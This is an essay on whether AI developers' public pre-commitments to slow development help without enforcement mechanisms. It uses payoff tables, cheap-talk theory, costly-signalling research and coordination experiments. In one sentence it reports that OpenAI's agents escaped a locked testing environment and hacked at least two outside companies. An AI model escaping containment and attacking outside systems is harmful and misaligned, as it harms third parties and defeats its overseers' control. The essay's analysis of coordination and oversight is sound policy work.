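# Whether public pre-commitments on AI help before coordination mechanisms exist

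## The problem that public pre-commitments are meant to solve

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. In 2026 the heads of several of them said publicly that AI was advancing faster than the work of making it safe. In response, they began to announce that they would delay a model, let outside assessors in, or wait before taking the next step. Some governments made announcements too. No body yet exists that could verify or enforce a joint slowdown, and it is an open question whether announcements help without such a body.

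The wish to slow down is now fairly common among AI industry leaders. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for "pacing", which means deliberately slowing gains in AI capability so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. The four biggest AI laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on one Saturday, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). At the end of November, OpenAI went further in *People must remain in control of the future* and proposed limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may outstrip people.

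More than a thousand employees of AI companies wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September and reports "a real competitive cost". It says it makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Anthropic and OpenAI also have money at stake. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), both have been preparing very large stock-market listings, although OpenAI has postponed its own until after 2026.

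Governments have been more guarded about pace. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, warned on 30 November that the speed of frontier AI brings huge risks, and in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) he asked other countries to agree on four guardrails. These cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, but not a slowdown. President Donald Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026).

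### Three forms of pre-commitment

A public pre-commitment is a public statement that stakes the speaker's reputation or legal position on a future action before the need for that action arises. Much of what companies and governments say about AI doesn't meet this definition. For example, a call for Congress to pass a law doesn't commit the caller to do anything. OpenAI's September pause was an act of restraint, whereas a public statement beforehand of what would make the company stop would have been a pre-commitment.

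A *unilateral promise* applies whatever others do. Anthropic made one on 30 November that does not depend on what OpenAI or Google does. It said it would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later models, as Landymore reported in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

A *conditional promise* applies only if named others act in a stated way. On the same day, Amodei suggested that Congress impose a wait of 60 to 90 days at the same point in development, according to an Axios article that appeared in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He would have made a conditional promise if he had said that Anthropic would observe the longer wait as soon as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did, but he did not. The difference between the two figures gives some idea of how much more a company will accept for everyone than it will take on by itself.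 Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that AI can be built safely, but that promise is still unilateral because the condition is Anthropic's own belief.

A *joint declaration* is a shared statement of intent or support that gives no signatory a specific, checkable duty. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in November that humans must always take part in military decisions that rely on AI. The US treasury secretary described the agreement on television, but no written statement from the talks contained it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. An outsider could hardly tell what either army would have to do differently, or what would count as a breach. Declarations like this are among the weakest pre-commitments because they put very little of anyone's reputation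 at risk.

The most developed promises in AI are *safety frameworks*, published policies in which a developer ties stated levels of model capability to required safeguards. The developer names a dangerous capability in advance, such as giving real help to someone building a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model reaches the stated level, the developer has promised to apply the matching safeguards, such as tighter security around the model or filters on what users can get from it. The policy takes the form of a unilateral promise with a trigger, the condition that brings the promise into force. Anthropic says it published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and more than 16 frontier companies had committed to follow similar plans before the Paris AI summit. The developer writes the policy, judges whether a model has reached the level,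 can revise the text, and can keep more than one policy. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, pointed out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

### What a coordination mechanism would contain

A coordination mechanism is an arrangement with agreed rules, a way to check compliance, and consequences for breaking the rules. People have proposed each part, but few have proposed all three together.

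A rule needs something to measure. OpenAI proposes capability thresholds based mainly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, which the company treats as its closest approximation to a model's IQ. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor the model. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* instead proposes that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, with each failed test triggering the next stage of a five-step scheme. Under either approach, somebody has to decide which safeguards are good enough, and that may be the hardest part of the rule to write. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, told Burnham in a letter that there is no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s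 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

Amodei proposes checking AI companies through embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would verify that a company follows its safety practices and keeps its commitments, and they would look at the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

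The proposals are least specific about consequences. OpenAI's November statement names no one to verify its thresholds and sets no penalty for crossing them. Amodei suggested that the government should have authority to block training or releases, arguing that only a legal mandate can bind every company. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, replied that this was regulatory capture because small firms, unlike large laboratories, cannot absorb the fixed costs of such rules. Both positions appear in Ya Libnan. Sacks's objection concerns who would bear the burden of a mechanism, not whether anything weaker than a legal mandate would bind the largest developers.

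Existing arrangements fall well short of the definition. The accord that several companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents and expect to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither step limits how fast anyone may develop AI. Burnham hopes for a "Manchester Compact" among the G20 countries, but their leaders will not meet to conclude it before November 2027.

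### Two games with different remedies

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show what a promise could change. In a simple game, two developers each choose either to restrain, meaning to slow down and accept checks, or to race. The table gives one developer's payoff for each combination of choices, and the rival's payoffs mirror them. Higher numbers are better, and the units are arbitrary.

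| This developer | Its rival | Payoff in the prisoner's dilemma | Payoff in the assurance game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrains | Restrains | 4 | 4 |
| Restrains | Races | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Restrains | 5 | 3 |
| Races | Races | 2 | 2 |

The two games differ only in the payoff for racing alone. In the *prisoner's dilemma* it is 5. If the rival shows restraint, a developer gets 5 by racing and 4 by showing restraint. If the rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by showing restraint. Each developer therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so they end up with 2 each when they could have had 4. In the *assurance game* the payoff for racing alone is only 3, perhaps because the lone racer also has to live with a more dangerous technology. Each developer now prefers to do whatever it expects its rival to do. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and which one the developers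 reach depends on what each believes about the other.

The two games need different remedies. In an assurance game, the developers lack only confidence in each other. Good evidence that the rival will hold back is enough to make holding back the better choice, so a believable promise, or an inspector who can report what the rival is doing, may solve the whole problem without any penalty. In a prisoner's dilemma, the same evidence can only do harm, because a developer that is sure of its rival's restraint can get 5 by racing. Changing the payoffs can help instead. Suppose a law takes 3 points from anyone who races. Racing alone then yields 2 and racing together yields minus 1, so restraint is better whatever the rival does. A penalty of 1.5 would only turn the game into an assurance game. Racing alone would yield 3.5, less than the 4 for joint restraint, but racing against a racer would still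 yield 0.5, compared with 0 for restraint. The developers would therefore still need confidence in each other.

It is not obvious whether the AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* calls their situation a classic prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all slow down together while whoever slows alone risks defeat. Both of those facts also hold in an assurance game. The games differ in how a developer would act if it were sure that its rivals were restraining themselves, and public statements are poor evidence of that. OpenAI's complaint that it does not know other companies' standards would fit an assurance game, but a company that meant to race past its rivals would have good reason to make the same complaint.

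Amodei supports slowing down, but he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". This combines a claim about what others would do with a claim about what he would want even if they all agreed. thezvi asked him to separate the two by saying whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included every relevant party, and presumed that the answer was no. If so, Amodei might rank joint pacing above a race but a joint pause below one, so the payoffs depend on which kind of restraint is offered.

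The payoffs also depend on who the players are. The usual fear is that if the United States slowed down, China would take the lead, which would put the payoff for restraining alone at or near 0. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* disputes this. It puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind, and estimates that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not closely follow American work, for instance by training on the outputs of American models. If American companies withheld new models, their Chinese rivals would have less to follow, so the gap might not shrink much. Limiting the computing power that American companies may use would shrink the lead, but probably not eliminate it. If the argument is right, restraining alone might be worth 3 to the United States rather than 0. With the other assurance-game payoffs unchanged, the United States would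 then do better to restrain whatever China did, and would need no promise from Beijing. The estimate is uncertain, and it does not apply to two American companies competing for the same customers.

### What "help" can mean

People who disagree about whether public promises help often have different results in mind. The simplest is *follow-through*, where the speaker does what it promised within the time it stated. Another is *matching*, where a rival then adopts the same or an equivalent promise. A promise might also lead to a coordination mechanism sooner, for example by testing a verification method that a law can later require of everyone. Finally, it may let others learn what the speaker wants, which helps in an assurance game even before anyone acts.

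A public promise can prompt a rival to match it without being fully kept or leading to a coordination mechanism. When Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, immediately said his company would do the same. Both companies let evaluators in, but one commentator, thezvi, judges that neither has given them the full employee-like access it promised, partly because each has intellectual property to protect. Amodei observes that the White House accord encouraged similar steps across the industry, but Axios reporters writing in Ya Libnan found no new laws and no real enforcement eleven weeks after his essay.

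Other combinations follow from the table. A developer that keeps its promise while its rival races has perfect follow-through but a payoff of 0. If both developers promise restraint and neither delivers, their actions match completely, but their payoffs return to 2 each and the public may believe the danger has passed. A developer that breaks its promise when keeping it becomes harder still reveals something to its rivals about what it wants, though not what it intended to reveal.

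## How an announcement changes what others expect

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Altman then told a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios. He gave up nothing by saying this, and the remark did not commit OpenAI to anything. It could affect the race only if it gave rivals some reason to expect OpenAI to behave differently.

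Economists call this kind of message *cheap talk* because it has no direct effect on anyone's payoff, binds nobody, and cannot be verified. Farrell and Rabin (1996) argue in *Cheap Talk* that, contrary to a common view, such messages can still matter, because listeners may act on them and those actions affect everyone's payoff. A speaker who would suffer from a listener's mistake has a reason to tell the truth.

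### When cheap talk informs

Farrell and Rabin give the example of Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer who does not. The employer wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an easier one if it is low. If Sally also wants the job that suits her, she will tell the truth, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing when she claims high ability, because she would claim it either way. Farrell and Rabin call a message *self-signalling* if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true.

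Most cases lie between these two. *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk* (Crawford, 1998) summarises a model of such cases that Crawford and Joel Sobel published in 1982. One party has private information and sends a message to the other, who then makes a decision that affects both. Their interests are similar but differ by a known amount. Crawford and Sobel showed that the message can be informative, but only if it is vague, and that it has to be vaguer the more the parties' interests differ.

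Suppose a developer knows how long it is willing to delay its next model, and its rival thinks any length from 0 to 12 months is equally likely. The rival wants to guess correctly, but the developer wants the guess to be one month too high. If the rival believed exact figures, the developer would always add a month, so the rival can't believe them. Now suppose the developer can only say "short", meaning under 4 months, or "long", meaning more. The rival will guess the middle of the range, which is 2 months for "short" and 8 for "long". A developer willing to wait 3 months would like the rival to guess 4, which is closer to 2 than to 8, so it truthfully says "short". At exactly 4 months it would like a guess of 5, which is equally far from both, and above 4 it prefers to say "long". The developer gains nothing by lying, and the rival learns something. If the developer wanted to exaggerate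 by 3 months or more, the rival would learn nothing even from these two words.

Cheap talk can also fail because the rival ignores everything the developer says. The developer then has no reason to choose its words carefully, so the rival is right to ignore them. Farrell and Rabin accept that this is always logically possible but find it absurd for people who share a language. Real listeners start from the ordinary meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

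Sally was talking about a fact, but a promise of restraint is about a future choice. Farrell and Rabin therefore add another test for statements of intention. A message is *self-committing* if, once the speaker thinks the listener believes it, the speaker has an incentive to follow through.

### How sure a developer has to be

In the assurance game from the payoff table, joint restraint pays 4, racing alone 3, joint racing 2 and restraining alone 0. Let *p* be the probability that a developer gives to its rival's restraint. Its expected payoffs are:

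- from restraining: 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*
- from racing: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2

Restraint is better when 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, that is, when *p* is above two thirds. At 50 percent, restraining is worth 2 and racing is worth 2.5. At 80 percent, restraining is worth 3.2 and racing is worth 2.8.

An announcement therefore helps if it lifts the rival's belief past two thirds. A rise from 20 to 60 percent doesn't change the rival's decision, but a smaller rise from 60 to 70 percent does. The threshold depends on the payoffs. If restraining alone had a payoff of 1 instead of 0, the threshold would fall to one half, so a developer that loses less by restraining alone needs less persuading.

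In the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone is worth 5, no belief about the rival makes restraint the better choice. Restraining is still worth 4*p*, but racing is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is 2 − *p* more. That gap shrinks from 2 to 1 as the developer becomes more confident that its rival will restrain. An announcement can help here only if it comes with something that changes the payoffs, such as a penalty for breach.

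### Aumann's objection

*Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), by the game theorist Robert Aumann, describes a problem with promises even in the assurance game. A developer that secretly plans to race gets 3 if its rival restrains and 2 if its rival races, so it wants the rival to restrain and has every reason to announce restraint itself. Aumann argued that because honest and dishonest developers would both make the announcement, it conveys no information about what either will do. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise is self-committing but not self-signalling in the assurance game, and neither in the prisoner's dilemma.

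The objection matters even if it is only partly right. Suppose the rival initially puts the chance of restraint at 50 percent. Every developer that means to show restraint announces it, and a share *q* of those that mean to race make the same announcement. After hearing the announcement, the rival should put the chance of restraint at 1/(1 + *q*), which is above two thirds only if *q* is below one half. If every would-be racer makes the announcement, *q* is 1 and the rival's belief stays at 50 percent. So the announcement works only if something stops more than half of the would-be racers from making it.

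Farrell replied that the order of events matters. Aumann's argument is compelling if a developer has already decided to race when it chooses what to say. But a developer may announce restraint before it has decided. If it then thinks its rival believes it, restraint gives it 4 and racing only 3, so it will want to keep its word. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the strength of Aumann's argument but still suspected that talk would help a good deal. Both positions are consistent, so experiments are needed to find out which one describes real people.

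### Experiments with assurance games

In *Communication in Coordination Games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) had pairs of players choose between a safe option and a cooperative one, with no messages, a non-binding message from one player, or simultaneous non-binding messages from both. In one of their games, each player earned 1,000 points if both cooperated. A player who chose the safe option got 800 whatever the partner did, and one who cooperated alone got nothing. Someone who plans to play safe in this game gains nothing from the partner's cooperation and so has no particular reason to lie, which means Aumann's objection barely applies here.

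Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, repeated that game and then changed the payoffs so that the objection applied. In the changed version, a player who chose the safe option got 900 if their partner cooperated and 700 if not. They recruited 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester, who played ten rounds with a different partner each time. When they allowed messages, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose" before choosing.

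Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, ran sessions with 252 people at a university in Barcelona. One player in each pair marked an intention on a slip of paper, which the experimenters carried to the other player. Charness used a prisoner's dilemma and three assurance games. All three assurance games were open to Aumann's objection, and one had the two-thirds threshold worked out above. The table gives the share of pairs in which both players cooperated.

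| Experiment | Who sends a message | Does a player who plays safe gain if the partner cooperates? | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | One player | No | 0% | 53% |
| Cooper and colleagues | Both players | No | 0% | 90% |
| Clark and colleagues, same payoffs | Both players | No | 2% | 70% |
| Clark and colleagues, changed payoffs | Both players | Yes | 5.5% | 18.5% |
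| Charness, three assurance games | One player | Yes | 16% | 86% |
| Charness, prisoner's dilemma | One player | Yes | Not tested | 2% |

Messages raised cooperation in every assurance game. Crawford interprets them as reassurance for players who already wanted the better outcome but feared being the only one to cooperate. That would explain why Cooper and colleagues got better results when both players sent messages, since each needed reassurance.

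The Manchester results also give Aumann considerable support. Players announced cooperation about as often in both versions of the game, but they kept their word far less often in the version where they could gain by lying. When both players had announced cooperation, both followed through in 137 of 148 cases in the original game and in only 32 of 130 in the changed one. Under the changed payoffs, cooperating made sense only if a player was at least seven-eighths sure that the partner would cooperate too. After a mutual promise, the partner cooperated about half the time, so players who trusted the promise did worse, on average, than those who ignored it. Talk also increased mismatches, in which one player cooperated and got nothing while the other played safe, from 27 to 47 percent of outcomes. For AI developers, a mismatch would be the worst result, because the careful company would fall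 behind and the race would go on.

Charness found almost the opposite. After an announcement of cooperation, his players cooperated about 94 percent of the time, far more often than was needed to make believing the announcement profitable. When he tried the changed Manchester payoffs with his own slips of paper, both players cooperated in 84 percent of pairs, compared with 18.5 percent in Manchester. He suggests that simultaneous messages may be harder to interpret when players can gain by lying, that a written slip may be more credible than a message on a screen, and that the two groups of students may have had different beliefs about each other. He does not claim to know which explanation is right.

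His test of Farrell's point about timing is more useful for judging real promises. In some sessions, everybody knew that the sender had to choose an action before marking the message. Joint cooperation fell to 38 percent. Two of the six groups cooperated almost throughout, two gave up almost entirely, and two remained mixed. An AI developer that promises to hold back a model it has not yet started resembles a sender in the more favourable position, who speaks before acting. A developer that has already bought the computing power and begun training gives its rivals more reason to ask what it has already decided.

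### When racing pays whatever others do

In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, senders announced cooperation in 71 of 90 cases and then cooperated in 7 of those 71. Their partners were hardly ever fooled. Marking a paper alone evidently did not make the students feel bound. Because the assurance games used the same procedure, the students' honesty in those games is more informative.

Other experiments found that communication helps in *social dilemmas*, the wider class of situations in which each person gains by not contributing although everyone would be better off if all contributed. Charness cites work by Isaac and Walker, who found communication very effective in getting people to pay for a shared good, and by Dawes and colleagues, who found that personal communication raised contributions significantly. Farrell and Rabin's explanation is that, when the stakes are moderate, people behave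 as if cooperating together gave them some satisfaction beyond the money, so each wants to cooperate if the other does. This turns a game whose monetary payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, in which reassurance works.

The form of communication seems to matter too. Charness suggests that more personal forms have more effect, with anonymous computer signals having the least, followed by written notes, spoken contact and face-to-face meetings. He reasons that breaking one's word after a personal exchange feels more like violating a social norm, even though the agreement is no more enforceable. Most corporate announcements are closer to the impersonal end of this ranking, since lawyers and press officers go over the text, and the executive who signs it may not be the person who later has to keep the commitment.

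### From students to companies and states

Nearly all of Charness's participants were undergraduates, and they earned about ten dollars. They played anonymously and were randomly re-paired each round, so nobody could build a reputation or take revenge. Frontier developers, however, are few and deal with one another for years. Charness notes that reputation may help coordination outside the laboratory, so in this respect his results may understate the effect of a company's promise.

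Other differences suggest that announcements may work less well in AI than in the experiment. The students saw what their partner had done at the end of every round, whereas a developer cannot see a rival's training runs, and a government can see even less of another government's secret programmes. Each student decided alone, but a promise by a company or state has to survive a change of chief executive or an election. There are also more than two developers, and Charness describes experiments by Van Huyck and colleagues in which small fixed groups settled on the best outcome but large groups did not.

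The experimenters also told their players the payoffs, while developers have to guess whether their rivals are in an assurance game. When payoffs are as large and uncertain as theirs, the satisfaction of cooperating, which can lead people to cooperate in a ten-dollar dilemma, may matter little. Students in Manchester and Barcelona can differ by more than 60 percentage points with the same payoffs, so we can't use laboratory rates to predict how often OpenAI or the Chinese government would keep its word. The comparison between games is more likely to carry over, because both Clark and colleagues and Charness found that people keep their promises less when the payoffs reward breaking them.

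### Common knowledge

A developer has to consider what its rival believes about it as well as what the rival wants, because the rival is making the same calculation. Suppose two developers would both prefer joint restraint, and each has privately learned that the other would too. Either may still suspect that the other has not heard of its preference or does not believe it. A developer that thinks its rival distrusts it will expect the rival to race, and will then race as well, even though it is sure the rival would prefer joint restraint.

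The remedy is *common knowledge*. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Experimenters approximate this by announcing the rules of a game to all the players at once. Charness describes an experiment in which Cachon and Camerer changed the payoffs so that players could make a net gain only by coordinating on a high choice. Groups moved towards better outcomes when the change was common knowledge, but not when players knew of it only privately.

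A public statement can have this effect even if nobody promises anything. Crawford reports an experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues in which players could not talk to each other but received a public, non-binding suggestion of what to choose. They coordinated 98 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent without a suggestion. But when the experimenters suggested an outcome that was unfair or worse for everyone, players followed the suggestion no more than a quarter of the time.

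### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter of 28 July 2026, because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". He also wanted AI companies to start designing such mechanisms voluntarily, before the US government got involved.

The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wanted these tools ready in case a slowdown "ever becomes necessary" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). No signatory promised to slow down, refuse any work, or act differently if the government declined. The personal comments beneath the letter do not necessarily represent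 any company's views.

Many of the signatories were senior. They included Amodei and several other founders of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and chief research officer Mark Chen, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon. The first-day count was 1,134 (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*), with 867 people named and 267 anonymous. The count rose to 1,171 and then 1,224 the next day, and Financial Express' *Anthropic CEO, tech leaders signal ‘real AI risk’* put it at 1,293. The blogger Simon Willison later gave 1,324, about six in seven of whom had signed by the end of the first day.

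Before the employees' open letter, an OpenAI researcher who worried about the pace of AI development might have supposed that researchers at Google did not, or that they thought nobody at OpenAI did. Afterwards, each could see the other's name and knew that the other could see theirs. thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. It did not say what would trigger this, so rivals still could not tell when, or whether, OpenAI itself would hold back.

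The letter asked only for preparation, so people could sign it whether or not they thought a slowdown was needed yet. thezvi praises the organisers for this wording, which attracted many signatures but limited what each one revealed about the signer's views. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* gives the example of Danny Sawyer of Google, who thinks deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. A rival cannot tell from a signature whether the signer shares Sawyer's doubts or wants to slow down at once. The letter may have made it common knowledge that a way of slowing down could be needed, but it gave people little reason to think any particular company was more than two-thirds likely to show restraint.

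The letter's reach was also mostly American. In a first-day copy of the list, Anthropic accounted for 533 signatures, OpenAI for 330, Google for 191, Meta for 62, and all other employers combined for only 18. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, wrote when he signed that the effort would work only if it was international. Chinese developers could read the letter, but American companies could learn almost nothing from it about what those developers would do.

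## What makes a unilateral promise believable

Students in Charness's prisoner's dilemma could break their word without penalty, and most did. A developer that wants rivals to believe its promise has to make breaking it expensive or impossible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) quotes the economist Thomas Schelling's paradox that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to ...", even though having more options is usually better. For example, if a developer promises to train no new model for six months but keeps its data centres idle and ready, its rivals will wonder whether it is about to change its mind. They will have much less reason to doubt the promise if it has leased those data centres to a weather service for the six months.

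Hardly any promise about AI closes off the alternative so completely. Most leave the speaker free to break its word, at a price.

### Four ways to pay for a promise

Political scientists studying threats of war identified the main kinds of loss that can make a commitment believable. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two. Leaders *tie their hands* when they say something in public that will lose them support at home if they don't follow through. They *sink costs* when they spend resources immediately, for example by mobilising troops. Leaders who tie their hands lose nothing if they follow through. Sunk costs can't be recovered either way, so they don't change what the leader will later want to do. They can only reveal what the leader already wants, because someone with other intentions might not have spent the resources.

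A signal's cost can come now or later, and it may or may not depend on what the speaker goes on to do. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, pointed out that Fearon's pair covers only two of these four combinations. *Instalment costs* fall due later whatever the speaker does, like the upkeep of a nuclear base in an ally's territory. *Reducible costs* are incurred at once, but the speaker can recover some of them by following through. A government that builds bomb shelters before a war, for example, benefits from them only if it fights.

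*Decoding Intentions* (2023), a report by Imbrie, Daniels and Toner for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the four types to AI.

| Type of cost | When the speaker pays | If it keeps its word | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | It pays nothing | A public commitment to test and evaluate models |
| Sunk | At once | The money is still gone | Large investments in testing facilities |
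| Instalment | Later | It still pays | Continuing verification of AI systems, or tools that account for the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible | At once | It recovers some of the cost | Investments in models whose workings people can interpret more easily |

Some of these examples fit loosely. Research on interpretable models may be worth its cost to a developer whether or not the developer keeps any particular promise, and in that case rivals can infer little about the promise from it. A public commitment to test models constrains the company only if somebody would notice and care that the tests had not happened.

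Sunk costs can make a promise of restraint believable in the assurance game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. In the assurance game from the payoff table, joint restraint yields 4, racing alone 3, joint racing 2 and restraining alone 0. Suppose a developer publicly burns 1.5 units before it promises restraint. If it then raced, it would end up with 1.5 at best, when it could have had at least 2 by racing without burning anything. Its rival can therefore infer that the developer means to restrain, which would leave the developer with 2.5 if the rival also restrains. The rival can't infer this in the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone yields 5, because a developer that burned 1.5 and fooled its rival would still end up with 3.5. The developer would be willing to burn up to 3 units to be believed.

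Patell and Guest reach a similar conclusion about states. They ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, since a frightened adversary might attack first. An aggressive United States would gain even more than a peaceful one from avoiding that attack, so it would pay the same sunk costs, wait until it was strong enough, and then do as it liked.

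Companies have sometimes shown costly restraint without promising it beforehand. According to NDTV, Amodei has said that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and held it back for fear of starting an arms race. *Decoding Intentions* treats the revenue that Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost. The delay is better evidence of what Anthropic wanted in 2022 than a statement would have been, but it may not show what Anthropic wants now. Patell and Guest call this difficulty *type shift*. An organisation's leaders and their aims change, so a signal that was honest when it was sent can go out of date.

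The financial cost is harder to estimate in a more recent case. In April 2026 Anthropic published a report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not intend to release to the public because of its skill at cyberattacks. It gave access to selected technology partners instead, according to the University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*. A rival could see that Anthropic had decided against a general release, but not how much money it had lost as a result.

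### How large the penalty has to be

Tied hands change the payoffs themselves, so they can work where sunk costs fail. Let *c* be the penalty a developer suffers if it promises restraint and then races, in the same units as the payoff table. In the prisoner's dilemma, its choice depends on what the rival does:

- If the rival restrains, keeping the promise pays 4 and breaking it pays 5 − *c*. The developer keeps its word if *c* is greater than 1.
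- If the rival races, keeping the promise pays 0 and breaking it pays 2 − *c*. The developer keeps its word only if *c* is greater than 2.

A developer that thinks its rival will show restraint with probability *p* keeps its own promise if the penalty for breaking it, *c*, is greater than 2 − *p*. If *p* is 0.5, the penalty has to exceed 1.5. A promise of restraint is therefore hardest to believe when everybody expects a race, which is also when people most want such a promise.

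Anthropic's position in 2026 fits this arithmetic. In June the company indicated that it would not pause alone. It said a slowdown would have to be coordinated worldwide, or the "least cautious" would get a chance to catch up, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. In November it promised, on its own, to wait 14 days. That wait helps a rival much less than an open-ended pause would, so a much smaller penalty could hold the company to it.

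A large enough penalty gives a developer reason to keep its promise, but it doesn't restrain a rival that has promised nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival gets 5 by racing while the developer holds back and 4 by also holding back. The next table shows what happens when the two choose at the same time and only one has made a promise.

| Penalty for breach | What the speaker does | What the rival does | Speaker's payoff | Rival's payoff |
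|---|---|---|---|---|
| No promise | Races | Races | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | Breaks its promise | Races | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1.5 | Breaks its promise | Races | 0.5 | 2 |
| 3 | Keeps its promise | Races | 0 | 5 |

The speaker does worse as its promise becomes more binding, and the rival never changes course. Fearon's model of crises has a comparable drawback. Quek notes that it suggests tying hands carries a greater risk of war than sinking costs. In a race, tied hands create the opposite problem, because the developer has to keep holding back while someone else pulls ahead.

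The same penalty helps far more in the assurance game. Once *c* is above 2, the rival can be certain that the speaker will restrain, so it prefers joint restraint, with a payoff of 4, to racing alone, with a payoff of 3. A smaller penalty also helps with Aumann's objection. A developer that has already decided to race gains at most 1 by fooling its rival, so any penalty above 1 removes its reason to lie.

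These thresholds are low because the payoffs in the table are low. If the payoff for racing alone were 50 instead of 5, the penalty would have to exceed 46 even against a restrained rival. Patell and Guest expect something like this with very powerful AI, and they add that the penalty may shrink as the temptation grows. A sum that looks enormous today could be trivial to the winner of the race, and a state that dominates all the others need not care much what they think of it. Patell and Guest call this the *power shift* problem, and they doubt that reputational damage alone could make a promise credible in those conditions.

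Patell and Guest are more optimistic about reducible costs, such as escrow. A developer might hand 3 units to a third party, who returns them if the developer shows restraint and keeps them if it races. This has the same effect as a penalty of 3 and doesn't depend on anyone's indignation. But both sides must trust the third party to decide whether the developer has broken its promise, and Patell and Guest concede that such arrangements are well outside what governments normally do.

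### Which costs people find convincing

Listeners may not reason like the players in a model, so Quek tested the four types on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read about a country that threatened war unless another withdrew from disputed territory. Quek varied the kind of cost attached to the threat and set its size at 0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants rated how likely the country was to carry out its threat, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

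| Type of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk, reducible and tied-hands costs made threats more believable. The rise for high instalment costs was small enough to be chance, perhaps because people discount a bill that falls due later. Low costs helped only when they were reducible, meaning the country could get its money back by following through. Quek relates this to Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may suggest the speaker was unwilling to send a bigger one. If this carries over to AI, a developer may gain nothing by attaching a token fine to its promise.

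The result may not carry over to AI developers, because participants judged an imaginary country's threat of violence, whereas a developer is promising not to do something profitable. Scores in the "no cost" column also range from 3.11 to 4.45, although none of those threats carried a cost, so the wording evidently mattered. It is therefore safer to compare scores within a row than to compare one type with another.

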